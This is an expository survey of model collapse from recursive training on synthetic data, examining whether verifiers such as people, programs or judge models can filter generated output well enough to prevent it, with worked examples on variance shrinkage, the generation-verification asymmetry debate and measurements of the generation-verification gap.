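# Human and machine feedback on synthetic data: can judging model output prevent model collapse?

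## How training on model output degrades a model, and what feedback is meant to change

Model collapse is the degradation of a machine-learning model trained on synthetic data, meaning examples that a model produced. Real data, such as prose that people wrote, photographs and measurements, come from the source the model should imitate. Synthetic data are now hard to keep out of a training set because text from chatbots accumulates on the web pages that developers collect. Developers also generate examples on purpose, because a model supplies them more cheaply than human annotators do. One proposed remedy for collapse is to have people, programs or other models judge the output, and to train only on what passes.

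Developers train a model, the generator, on real data and sample a new dataset from it. They then train a successor on that dataset, sample from the successor, and repeat. If every model copied its training distribution perfectly, the distribution would stay the same from round to round. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) attributes the drift to three errors that compound over the generations.

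Finite samples are the main source of error. If a training set holds M examples, an event with probability below 1/M appears less than once on average, and an event that doesn't appear is lost to every later model. Limited capacity also causes errors. For example, a single bell curve fitted to two separate clusters places probability in the empty space between them, no matter how many examples are used. Imperfect fitting comes from biases in the training algorithm or a poorly chosen objective, and it would remain even with unlimited data and a model large enough to represent anything.

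### A worked example

Finite sampling alone is enough to cause collapse. Suppose a normal (Gaussian) distribution is fitted to n = 100 real values by maximum likelihood, which picks the mean and variance that make the observed values most probable. Each later round fits a new normal distribution to 100 values drawn only from the previous one. The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the values from their own mean. This is smaller than their average squared distance from the true mean, so the expected fitted variance is only 1 − 1/n, or 0.99, times the true variance. The same shrinkage applies in every round, so after 100 rounds the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original.

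Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the bias and holds the expected variance constant, but Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) prove in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that the variance in any single run still goes to zero with probability one. The errors multiply, so a 10% overestimate followed by a 10% underestimate leaves 99% of the original variance. The average stays constant only because a shrinking fraction of runs reach very large variances. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues for defining collapse by the probable outcome of a single run, because a developer runs the loop only once and does not benefit from that average.

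The decline is slow when samples are plentiful. Suresh and colleagues derive a bound that guarantees, for n = 100 samples, a 90% chance that the standard deviation has fallen below a tenth of its starting value after about 1,840 rounds. The number of rounds grows in proportion to n. For a corpus of a million words regenerated each round, their bounds imply that a word that starts with 500 occurrences has a better than 99.99% chance of surviving 50 rounds, while a word that starts with one has at most about a 6% chance. Both results assume near-optimal estimators. Neural networks add capacity and fitting errors, which more data does not remove.

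### The founding results

Shumailov and colleagues circulated their findings in 2023 and published them in *Nature* the year after. Their language experiment used Meta's OPT-125m, a model with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, had it continue every block of 64 tokens (words or word fragments), and fine-tuned the next generation on the continuations. They measured perplexity, which is high when a text is improbable under a model, and compared later generations with the model fine-tuned on real text. Perplexity on real text rose when later generations saw no original data, but only slightly when each round included a random 10% of the original. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers led to a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. They generated text by beam search, which probably sharpened the effect because it looks for high-probability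 continuations and so thins out unusual text before any training error comes into play.

Alemohammad and colleagues (2023) studied image generators. According to the summary in *Improving Fairness and Mitigating MADness in Generative Models* (2024), the quality and diversity of the images fell over successive rounds of training, and the researchers named the condition Model Autophagy Disorder (MAD), after mad cow disease.

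In *A Tale of Tails*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) studied scaling laws, the regular patterns by which a model's error falls as its size or its training set grows. They found that when the training data includes synthetic data, these patterns can shift with each generation or break down altogether, and models can lose skills they once had. They compared the results with the improvement that the same amount of real data would bring. By that standard, a model could be collapsing even if it performed no worse than the one before it, because extra data had stopped improving it.

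### Replacing real data, or adding to it

Much of the early work discarded the old data after each round. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested what happens if developers keep the real data and add each round's synthetic data to it. They trained small language models, of 9 to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote those stories, so "real" here means only that they were the original data for the models to imitate. Error on held-out stories rose when each generation's output replaced the previous dataset, but at every model size and sampling setting they tried, it stayed level or fell when the output accumulated.

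They also analyze linear regression exactly. In this setting, a model fits a straight-line relationship to noisy labels and then produces the labels for the next model. The table shows the expected test error as a multiple of the first model's error.

| Training set in each round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest synthetic data only, fixed size | 10 | 100 | grows without limit |
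| Newest synthetic data only, growing size | 2.9 | 5.2 | grows without limit, slowly |
| Real data plus all synthetic data so far | 1.55 | 1.63 | at most π²/6, about 1.64 |

Accumulation bounds the error by diluting each round's noise. Round i supplies a fraction 1/i of the accumulated data, so its noise adds 1/i² to the squared error, and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … converges to π²/6. Accumulation also gives later models more data. The middle row shows that this helps but doesn't explain the whole advantage, because without the real data the error is still unbounded.

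The Gaussian example behaves the same way. *Context Collapse* (2026) gives a formula for refitting the curve to all the data so far. Taking expectations of that formula shows that round i multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/(i²n). With n = 100, the expected variance never falls below about 98% of the original, whereas it goes to zero if new data replaces the old each round.

By 2025 the dispute had moved to which training setup resembles practice. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that replacing earlier data with model output does not, because nobody discards existing web data after training a model. They expect average error to stay bounded as synthetic data accumulate alongside real data. Schaeffer also co-wrote the accumulation paper, so this is not independent support. *Position* cites opposing work by Dohmatob, Feng, Subramonian and Kempe, who hold that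 degradation generally persists unless the synthetic share of the training data shrinks towards zero. The two positions conflict less than they seem, because they use different baselines. An error 1.64 times the original is bounded but still worse than training on real data alone would give.

Later work has mostly refined the conditions under which collapse occurs. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) examines networks of models that train on one another's output. A model in such a network can remain stable on synthetic data alone, provided the models that supply its data draw on stable sources. Contamination spreads from models without stable sources to those that train on their output, directly or through other models. Another line of research, which includes *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), mixes fresh real data into every training round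 and calculates how much weight to give it.

Remedies that reserve a fixed share, or a calculated weight, for real data require telling real data from synthetic, which people who collect text from the web usually can't do. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, a small-scale preprint, make the same objection to accumulation. That overstates the problem, because adding new data to existing data requires no labels.

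### Rival definitions of collapse

Schaeffer and colleagues reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse, some of which conflict. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) notes that the field still had no general definition at the end of 2025. Three of the eight definitions matter most for judging a remedy.

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, count it as collapse when a model trained on generated data performs worse than the generator, which can be tested after a single round of training. Gerstgrasser and colleagues, in their mathematical analysis, use the word only for error that grows without bound over many rounds. Shumailov and colleagues call the loss of rare cases early collapse. This loss may barely change the average error, because rare cases contribute so little to it.

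Whether a result counts as collapse can depend on the definition. Alemohammad and colleagues trained a generator of face images on a growing set of synthetic pictures. Its error, a statistical distance from real photographs, doubled by the fifth round and then leveled off. The researchers called this collapse because they counted any increase in error. Gerstgrasser and colleagues counted only an increase without limit, so they cited the same figure as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse.

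Even in the Gaussian example, whether the model collapses depends on the definition. With the unbiased variance estimate, the expected error of the replacement loop grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues show that this growth comes from the fitted mean wandering away from the true mean, not from the vanishing spread. With maximum likelihood, the mean's steps shrink along with the variance, and its expected squared distance from the true mean levels off at the original variance. The error of that loop is therefore bounded, even though the fitted distribution ends with no spread and loses every rare case.

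A remedy can likewise succeed under one definition of collapse and fail under another. In tests by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, a face generator trained on accumulated data degraded far more slowly than one trained on replaced data, and its pictures still varied by gender, but glasses and accessories disappeared. *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (2023) measured diversity by the number of character edits separating one output from another, and found that it fell by 22% even when the dataset expanded each round. Larger shares of fresh real data slowed the decline but did not stop it. Judging can also reduce diversity. In an example in *When AI Eats Itself* (2024), keeping only the high-quality images of handwritten digits for the next round made them less varied. Schaeffer and colleagues expect average error to stay bounded and models to lose some rare cases, though they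 do not know how many or how fast.

### The loop with a judge in it

In a closed loop, the original real data are the only source of information about the world, and each round of resampling can lose some of it. According to *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024), research on such loops had found ways to make the degradation level off, but no way to prevent it completely without outside knowledge. Fresh real data provide such knowledge, and so can a verifier, meaning whatever judges a candidate example.

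*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the altered loop as generate, verify, retrain. The generator produces many candidates, the verifier accepts or rejects each one, and developers train the successor on the accepted ones, a procedure known as rejection sampling. The successor then becomes the next generator. Some versions use scores to weight or rank the candidates instead of a plain yes or no.

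A verifier can remove the wrong answers and garbled sentences that a model produces because of limited capacity and imperfect fitting, but it cannot restore rare cases that the generator no longer produces. It can also let bad examples through (false accepts) or discard good ones (false rejects). Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, add that a verifier changes how many examples remain and which parts of the distribution they cover, so the accuracy of the remaining answers does not alone determine how good the next model will be.

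Verifiers may be people, programs or learned scorers, and their judgements rest on different knowledge. People can judge almost any sort of output, from the realism of an image to the usefulness of a summary, but their time is expensive. Programs cost less and give consistent results on tasks with checkable answers. A compiler can test whether code is valid, an answer key can show whether a sum is correct, and a symbolic deduction engine can confirm a geometry proof. Learned scorers can judge output when no such check exists. They include reward models trained on human judgements, image classifiers that separate plausible pictures from implausible ones, and language models used as judges.

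Any of these is an external verifier if it holds information the generator lacks. Developers can also use the generator itself, by having it grade its own answers or by keeping the answers on which its samples agree. Self-verification adds no new facts, so any gain has to come from the model being better at recognising a good answer than at producing one. Feng and colleagues base their whole case for verification on the claim that recognising a good answer is easier, for both people and machines.

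## The argument that judging is easier than producing

Recognising a good answer may well be easier than producing one, but that alone does not make judged output good training data. The full argument has five premises:

1. For many tasks, checking a candidate costs less than finding one.
2. The tasks that matter for training are of this kind.
3. The verifier at hand has the skill to do the checking.
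4. The verifier's mistakes do not coincide with the generator's.
5. Judging items one by one is enough to make a good dataset.

The slogan "verification is easier than generation" covers only the first premise, and people use it for three different claims. The first, from computational complexity, is that as problems of a certain type grow, the work of solving them grows faster than the work of checking a solution. The second is that a particular verifier can separate a particular model's good outputs from its bad ones. The third is that people can often evaluate work they could not have done themselves. None of these claims implies the others. For example, a language model may be bad at checking a task that is easy to check in principle, and people's ability to judge smartphones doesn't depend on a complexity theorem.

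Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI (work on making AI systems behave as people intend), did much to popularise the slogan. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) he called it "a very general principle that holds across many domains". His examples in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023), mix the claims. The theory of NP problems, explained below, concerns complexity, while his other examples concern people. Spectators can see who is winning a match without being able to play well, and choosing a smartphone is easier than building one. He allowed for exceptions such as cryptography, where encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he said only that evaluation is easier "for a lot of tasks that we care about", which is easier to defend but does not specify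 the tasks.

### Problems that are easy to check

Sudoku is the standard example. A program can check a completed grid by confirming that every row, column and box contains the digits 1 to 9 and that the printed clues are unchanged. It may have to try many combinations and back out of dead ends to find the solution itself.

A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point exactly once and returns to the start. A network of 20 points with a link between every pair has about 60 quadrillion such routes. If some links are missing, there may be only a few, or none. Checking a proposed route takes 20 lookups, one for each link. Some algorithms avoid trying every route, but in the worst case, the running time of every known algorithm grows exponentially with the number of points.

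Both problems, with Sudoku extended to grids of any size, belong to the class NP. Roughly, these are the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The class P contains the problems that a computer can also solve in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which would mean that some problems have no quick method of solution even though a proposed solution is quick to check, but nobody has proved it. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) calls generating a solution "provably harder" than checking one for many problems, but the proof depends on P ≠ NP.

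Botta, Li and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to text generation in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*. They consider a generator that writes strings of zeros and ones. Each position stands for a number, and a string is acceptable if the numbers marked with a one add up to a given target. Checking a string only requires adding up the marked numbers. Producing an acceptable string is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in NP, because a fast method would also solve the knapsack problem of choosing items whose weights add up to a fixed total. This holds even if the generator gives every string some chance of appearing.

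These results describe how hard the worst cases become as problems grow, so they don't show that an ordinary maths exercise in a training set is harder for a language model to solve than to check. They also don't account for how many candidates a developer must generate and check to find a correct one. If a generator produces a correct answer with probability p, this takes 1/p candidates on average. If generating and checking each candidate costs one cent in total, a correct example costs two cents on average when half the candidates are correct, and $10,000 when one in a million is.

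A verifier can reduce the number of calls to the generator if it can judge unfinished answers. Botta and colleagues give an example in which only one string of D binary digits is acceptable and the generator guesses each digit at random. With D = 20, generating whole strings and discarding the wrong ones takes about 21 million calls on average. A perfect verifier of partial strings, which checks after each digit whether an acceptable ending still exists, cuts this to 40. But such a verifier is much harder to build than one that checks finished work. In the knapsack task, it would have to solve the NP-hard problem to determine whether a partial string could still reach the target.

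There is also a statistical argument for the asymmetry, which doesn't depend on P ≠ NP. Davidson and colleagues cite the result from learning theory that a boundary between two classes is generally easier to learn than the full distribution of the data. Suppose each example has 20 yes-or-no features. A table of how often every combination occurs needs 1,048,575 independent numbers, while a judge that adds up the weights of the features marked yes and compares the total with a threshold needs 21. The difference shrinks if the boundary between good and bad examples is complicated.

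Judging can also be easier because its output is shorter. A language model can give a verdict in one word, whereas an answer may run to hundreds of tokens, each of which can be wrong. If each of 300 tokens independently has a 99% chance of being right, the whole answer is right only about 5% of the time. This exaggerates the difficulty, because real models can sometimes recover from a mistake. A one-word verdict is also easy to get right by luck, so directly comparing the accuracy of verdicts and answers is misleading.

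Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, show that a model can judge answers well without being able to produce them. They trained Pythia-1B, a one-billion-parameter language model, on pairs of routes through a network, one a Hamiltonian cycle and the other not. They scored each route by how much training had raised the probability the model gave it. On new networks, the true cycle scored higher 99.3% of the time, but the model could not generate a single correct cycle, even for networks in its training set.

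They also prove that, in general, a model can learn to rank every correct answer above every incorrect one even if training raises its chance of producing a correct answer by no more than a constant factor. If that chance starts at one in a trillion and grows tenfold, the model is still useless as a generator. The experiment is good evidence that learning to judge doesn't require learning to produce. It also shows the limit of filtering, because a developer who used this excellent judge to filter the same model's attempts would have had no correct answers to keep.

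### Problems that are easy to produce but hard to check

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objects that the complexity argument is close to circular. NP is by definition a class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the argument can show at most that checking is easier than producing when checking is easy. *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, his post on the forum LessWrong, gives the counterexample of computer programs that eventually stop. Writing one is easy, but Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it stops.

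The number of correct answers explains much of the difference. Chandak, Goel and colleagues point out in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) that if a question has exactly one correct answer, anyone who can produce it can also check a candidate by comparing the two. Checking is therefore never much harder than producing. When there are many correct answers, this shortcut fails because a correct candidate may differ from the checker's own answer. Producing a correct answer also gets easier, since someone who guesses at random from S possible answers, A of them correct, needs S/A guesses on average.

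Chandak and colleagues give the example of a request for two networks with different structures. This is easy to meet by drawing two networks with different numbers of links. Deciding whether an arbitrary pair differs in structure is much harder, and no known method does it in polynomial time for every pair. Chandak and colleagues call this problem NP-hard, but nobody has proved that it is. A problem with many correct answers can still have answers that are easy to check. For example, half of all whole numbers are odd, and you can tell whether a number is odd from its last digit.

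One respondent to Wentworth's post accepts the logic but doubts that it matters in practice. A person asked for a pile of sand more than six inches tall can make one that is twelve inches tall. Judging a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take precise instruments and a definition of "tall", but the person who asked for it can just say "make it taller". Similarly, developers who filter synthetic data don't have to judge every candidate correctly, because they can throw away the doubtful ones and generate more. Doing so skews the dataset towards answers that are easy to check.

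Producers can also make checking easier by supplying evidence. In *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024), the mathematician John D. Cook uses the example of factoring. Finding the two large prime factors of a number is practically impossible, but multiplying proposed factors to check them takes a split second. A commenter on Wentworth's post gives a reverse example: it is easy to produce a number with exactly two prime factors, by multiplying two primes, but very hard to confirm that someone else's number has this property. Checking becomes easy if the producer also supplies the factors. A verifier of synthetic data may therefore do better with worked solutions than with bare answers, if it can follow the working.

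Evidence of this kind is easiest to supply for claims that something exists. A single input on which a program fails proves that it has a flaw, but showing that it has no flaw means ruling out failure on every possible input. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take almost 600 years. Programmers can sometimes prove a program correct instead, but they must first write down exactly what "correct" means, and for ordinary software that can take as much work as writing the code.

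Leike's favourite example avoids the problem by changing the question. He says that confirming a bug someone else has pointed out is easier than finding it. In the LessWrong discussion, a defender of the slogan asks for an example of a software flaw that stays hard to confirm even after someone has pointed it out. Another participant answers that people would rarely notice such cases, so a lack of known counterexamples is weak evidence, and suggests looking for them in a contest for obfuscated code. The defender replies that some domains allow a direct test, since anyone who claims to have found a security hole can prove it by breaking in. The defender also reports looking at results from a contest for underhanded code and finding that laypeople could quickly recognise the attacks once someone pointed them out. This is a good case for using verifiers to reject flawed examples, but it does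 not justify using them to certify the examples that remain.

### Which training tasks have cheap checks

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, AI researcher Jason Wei proposes that the easier it is to verify solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five conditions: people agree on what a good solution is, each check takes no more than a few seconds, many checks can run at once, the results closely track the quality of the solutions, and solutions can be ranked rather than only passed or failed.

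Wei supports the law by observing that AI has solved most of the field's benchmarks, nearly all of which meet the first four conditions. But this sample is selected because, as he says, a benchmark that failed those conditions would struggle to become popular. The benchmarks therefore show that AI can master many checkable tasks, but they include few uncheckable ones for comparison.

He accepts that some tasks are no easier to check than to do. Verifying the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and confirming that someone else's data-processing program works can take as long as writing one. Fact-checking an essay may take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a moment, but it would take years to find out whether it benefits the general population.

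Developers can make checking easier by doing some of the work in advance. With an answer key, a program can mark any number of attempts at a maths problem, and a good set of tests does the same for code. If preparing the key takes an amount of work K and developers use it on N candidates, it adds K/N to the work of checking each one, so preparing it is worthwhile when they sample the same problem many times. This doesn't help with problems that nobody has solved, unless the problem's own rules are enough to check an answer, as in Sudoku.

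Davidson and colleagues distinguish three kinds of gap between judging and producing, which support the argument to different degrees. A *computational* gap appears in tasks such as puzzles, mathematics and code, where solutions are hard to produce because they must be searched for, but there is often a clear way to check them. The complexity argument applies most directly to these tasks.

A *factual* gap is the difference between recognising a fact and recalling it, as when someone picks out a name from a list that they could not have remembered unaided. A judge can't work out the answer to "What is the capital of France?" from the question alone, so the judge must have learned it or be able to look it up. Psychologists have long studied this gap in people, and Davidson and colleagues found that language models learned to recognise invented facts before they could produce them. The statistical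 argument is more relevant here than complexity theory.

An *aesthetic* gap is the difference between being able to appreciate a work and being able to create one. Readers can admire Shakespeare's prose without being able to match it, and language models have preferred stronger models' writing to their own. This gap may well be real, but it is hard to measure because there is no objective standard for grading the judge. Aesthetic tasks also fail Wei's condition that people agree on what a good solution is.

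Tasks from all three groups matter for training, but the early experiments on collapse did not use the group that is easiest to check. Shumailov and colleagues generated continuations of Wikipedia text, and other researchers generated children's stories and pictures of faces. No answer key exists for the next paragraph of an encyclopedia article. A judge would have to check every factual statement in it, as in Wei's essay example, and then decide whether it reads like a real article. The premise that training tasks are easy to check therefore holds for much of mathematics and code, but is doubtful for the general text and images used in those experiments.

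Leike applies the slogan to alignment research, which he hopes AI systems will one day do under human supervision. *Can we safely automate alignment research* also distinguishes between kinds of work within that field, and is more optimistic about work that people can evaluate through experiments or formal methods. The work within a field probably varies too much for a single claim about how easy it is to judge.

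### Whether the verifier has the skill

Even when a task is easy to check, the available judge may not be able to check it. Chandak and colleagues asked Qwen language models to judge each option of multiple-choice questions separately, and counted a question as verified only if the model accepted the right option and rejected all the others. By this strict measure, the models were about as good at verifying as at answering without options, though the smaller ones were worse at verifying.

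A small model can grade answers well if it is given the correct answer. The same researchers had language models grade maths answers and compared the grades with those of a reliable rule-based program, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. DeepSeek v3, which has 671 billion parameters, scored 0.72 without the reference answer and 0.98 with it. A model with only 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 with the reference answer, because it only had to tell whether two expressions meant the same thing. In *Rethinking verifiability*, Kim similarly distinguishes problems that come with their own test from problems that can be verified only with privileged information, such as the official solutions to a maths competition.

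The skill a verifier needs also depends on how often the generator is right. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer and 1% of incorrect ones. If half the candidates are correct, 99% of those that pass are correct. If only one candidate in a thousand is correct, only about 9% of those that pass are correct. A verifier therefore needs the lowest false-accept rate on hard problems, where a good judge would be most valuable.

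The dispute over human judges is about whether they know what to look for. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth disagrees with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who, as Wentworth understands him, thinks that checking solutions is generally easy. Wentworth expects that if he researched almost any object in his house, from the keyboard to the refrigerator, he would find defects that make his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to avoid. Because buyers don't notice such defects, manufacturers have little reason to fix them. Leike draws the opposite lesson from smartphones.

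Wentworth is predicting what he would find if he looked, and he concedes that testing this would be costly. One commenter reports the opposite experience. When he learns more about popular products, he mostly finds good design decisions that he had not appreciated. The disagreement is partly about the standard. Buyers can judge well enough whether a phone is better than the alternatives, but not whether it has hidden defects. Similarly, Wei says any layperson can quickly verify that a website like Instagram works, but a layperson who sees the photos load still can't tell whether the site stores passwords safely.

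Other judgements are hard because the judge has no clear standard to apply, and more computing power wouldn't supply one. One participant in the discussion argues that choosing the best refrigerator for one's long-term values lies outside NP. Another replies that it is not a computational problem at all, because nobody can write down what would count as the right answer.

Leike accepts that people's ability to evaluate tasks has a limit. In his 2023 talk, he says that AI progress lets models do harder tasks but does not make people any better at evaluating them. He proposes giving the human judge an AI assistant. People would first train assistants on tasks they can evaluate alone, then use those assistants to help evaluate harder tasks, and so on. He says that knowing when the judge can trust the assistant is an open problem. He later told Transformer, a publication about AI, that alignment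 was still "on easy mode" because models weren't really superhuman yet.

William Saunders, Leike and colleagues ran an early test of the idea in 2022. They distinguished between generating an answer, discriminating (telling a good answer from a bad one) and critiquing (pointing out what is wrong with an answer). Critiquing matters because it can direct a human judge to a specific sentence, while a bare verdict gives the judge nothing to check. They had language models write critiques of summaries and showed the critiques to human evaluators. According to Leike, the critiques helped evaluators find more flaws, whether the summaries came from a model, from a person, or from a person who had planted a subtle error. He described the effect as still fairly subtle.

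### When verifier and generator make the same mistakes

A verifier can be accurate on average and still miss the errors a generator makes. Davidson and colleagues note that a judge can reject "Banana" as the capital of France much more easily than "London". A language model's wrong answers tend to be more like "London", because the model produces text that resembles its training data. Tests that use random or absurd errors will therefore overstate how well a verifier filters real output.

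Filtering can be much less effective when the verifier and the generator learned from the same sources and share many misconceptions. Suppose a generator is right half the time and a verifier accepts 90% of its correct answers. If the verifier also accepts 10% of the wrong ones, as it did on a test set of unrelated errors, 90% of the accepted answers will be correct. If shared misconceptions lead it to accept 60% of the wrong ones, only 60% of the accepted answers will be correct. If it accepted wrong answers as readily as right ones, the accepted answers would be no more accurate than the unfiltered ones.

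The complexity and statistical arguments both compare how difficult two tasks are, so neither rules out the possibility that a judge with the easier task shares a blind spot with the generator. Independent information does more to prevent shared blind spots. A compiler applies the same rules however common a mistake is on the internet, although a set of tests may omit a case that the generator also overlooks.

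Researchers can measure a judge's skill without an answer key by planting errors, as in the experiment by Saunders and colleagues. They take a real answer, introduce a flaw, show each judge either the original or the altered version, and see who finds the flaw. This measures how well judges detect planted flaws, which Leike acknowledged in his talk may be easier to find than natural ones. He said that planted flaws should ideally resemble those that occur naturally.

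The problem gets worse when something is searching for the verifier's weak points. One reply in the discussion of Wentworth's post argues that verification is hardest under adversarial pressure, because the verifier must then work on any input, including those chosen to fool it. A developer who samples thousands of candidates and keeps the highest-scoring one is also searching for the verifier's errors, even if nobody intends to deceive it, because a wrong answer is kept whenever it gets the highest score.

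### From good items to a good dataset

Even judging every item correctly would not guarantee good training data. Botta and colleagues distinguish between producing one acceptable string and producing acceptable strings in the right proportions, which is harder. One acceptable string is enough for some purposes, such as proving a theorem. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that Wei describes as a clever form of guess-and-check, searches for the best solution to a single problem, such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven smaller ones. But a model trained on a dataset also learns how often things appear in it, so the proportions matter.

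Filtering can distort those proportions even when every verdict is right. Botta and colleagues prove this for a verifier that checks text token by token. Suppose a string of three binary digits is acceptable if it contains at least one zero. Seven strings qualify, and a generator that picks digits at random should produce each equally often. The verifier accepts a one in the first or second position because a zero could still follow. After two ones, it rejects a third, so a string that begins with two ones always ends in zero. As a result, 110 appears a quarter of the time and each of the other six an eighth of the time.

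Rejecting only complete strings avoids this distortion and keeps the accepted strings in the generator's own proportions. Those proportions may already differ from the real data's, and a judge who sees one item at a time can't detect the difference. For example, such a judge would accept a thousand correct proofs that all use the same method.

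## Measuring the gap between producing and judging in language models

A verifier that helps one generator may be useless to another, so researchers measure the two as a pair. The usual measure is the generation-verification gap, which *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines as the increase in the average quality of a generator's outputs when they are filtered or reweighted using a verifier's scores.

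### The gap and the relative gap

Call the generator f, the verifier g, and the average quality of the generator's outputs J(f). If answers are simply right or wrong, J(f) is the generator's accuracy. The verifier's score gives each answer a weight. Multiplying the generator's probability for each answer by its weight, and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one, gives a new distribution of answers. In rejection sampling, accepted answers have a weight of one and rejected answers a weight of zero. The gap is:

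gap(f, g) = J(f reweighted by g) − J(f)

Suppose a generator gives ten answers to a question and four are right. A verifier accepts three of the right answers and two of the wrong ones. Three of the five accepted answers are right, so accuracy rises from 40% to 60%, a gap of 20 points.

The relative gap divides this gain by the generator's distance from a perfect score. Here the distance is 60 points, so the relative gap is one third. Song and colleagues introduced the relative gap because a generator that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one point, and its few remaining errors are probably subtle.

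Over many questions, the relative gap is the average of the ratios for each question, so it can be negative when the gap is positive. For example, suppose filtering raises accuracy on a hard question from 10% to 30% and lowers it on an easy one from 90% to 80%. The gap is +5 points, but the relative gap is the average of +22% and −100%, which is −39%.

The gap for a yes-or-no filter on one question is positive whenever the verifier accepts right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. In the example with ten answers, it accepts three quarters of the right answers and one third of the wrong ones. A verifier with the same rates would raise a generator's accuracy from 80% to 90%, which is a gap of only 10 points but a relative gap of one half. A more accurate generator can therefore have a smaller gap and a larger relative gap even if the verifier's accuracy on right and wrong answers is unchanged,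 so measuring the verifier's skill requires both acceptance rates.

The gap can also be negative. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) use a majority vote as the verifier, treating the model's most common answer as correct. If the six wrong answers in the example all differ, the vote keeps only the four right ones and accuracy rises to 100%. But if five of the wrong answers agree, the vote keeps those five and accuracy falls to zero. Shafayat and colleagues expect voting to provide a useful training signal as long as the gap stays positive.

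Song and colleagues measure the gap before any retraining, because a retrained model can score better for reasons unrelated to judging. In one experiment, two models trained on filtered answers became more accurate than those answers because they had learned to write the final answer in the format the benchmark required.

### Gains on school mathematics

Song and colleagues tested models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. They used base models, which developers have trained to predict text but not yet tuned to follow instructions, because that tuning can include self-judging and so confuse the results. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and then judged each of them by one of three methods:

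- **Multiple choice:** the model labels an answer "Correct" or "Incorrect", and the probability it gives to "Correct" is the score.
- **Chain of thought:** the model writes a short justification, then gives a verdict or a mark out of ten.
- **Tournament:** the model compares answers in pairs, and the winners advance to the next round.

The main test was GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. The table shows the Qwen-2 models' results on GSM8K, trivia questions and small Sudoku puzzles, with gaps in percentage points.

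| Model size (parameters) | Maths accuracy | Maths gap | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 26.2% | 0.6 | 6.5% | −0.1 | 0.7% | −0.1 |
| 1.5 billion | 48.8% | 2.8 | 13.9% | 0.0 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 76.4% | 2.0 | 29.1% | 0.8 | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| 72 billion | 81.7% | 2.1 | 41.5% | 0.3 | 8.8% | 17.0 |

The maths gaps come from keeping answers marked at least eight out of ten. They are modest and don't grow steadily with model size. The relative gap does grow, from 1.6% for the smallest model to 10.0%, 13.7% and 14.3% for the larger ones. Song and colleagues report that, under some judging methods, the relative gap rises with pre-training computation, and they suggest that the rise is proportional to the logarithm of that computation. Their figures mostly fit this pattern, although the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 model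 has a lower relative gap than the 4-billion one. The pattern did not hold for the instruction-tuned Qwen models they tested.

This trend is weaker evidence of better judging than it seems. Larger models also generate more accurately, and the relative gap rises with the generator's accuracy even when the verifier's acceptance rates stay the same. Filtering closes a larger share of the remaining distance to a perfect score in larger models, but the results don't show how much of the improvement comes from skill at checking.

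Song and colleagues also conclude that small models can't improve by judging themselves, because nearly all the judging methods gave them no gain. This conclusion is too strong for some of the models they name. When they kept only the 30% of answers with the highest multiple-choice scores, accuracy rose by 4.6 points for the smallest Qwen-2 model and 2.3 points for the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2. The conclusion fits the smallest Qwen-1.5 model better, since no method raised its accuracy by even half a point.

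The judging method can determine whether filtering helps or hurts. Multiple choice produced some of the largest gains but also some large losses. Keeping the top fifth of answers by multiple-choice score lowered the accuracy of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 model by 5.6 points, whereas filtering by the same model's justified verdicts raised it by 1.8. Combining methods can also help. For the largest Qwen-2 model, multiple choice, verdicts and marks each gave a gain of 2.1 to 2.5 points, while keeping only the answers that passed all three gave a gain of 3.7.

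A gap near zero may mean the researchers asked for the judgement in the wrong way. The reported gains may be slightly too high, because Song and colleagues chose the cut-off scores that worked best in their own analysis.

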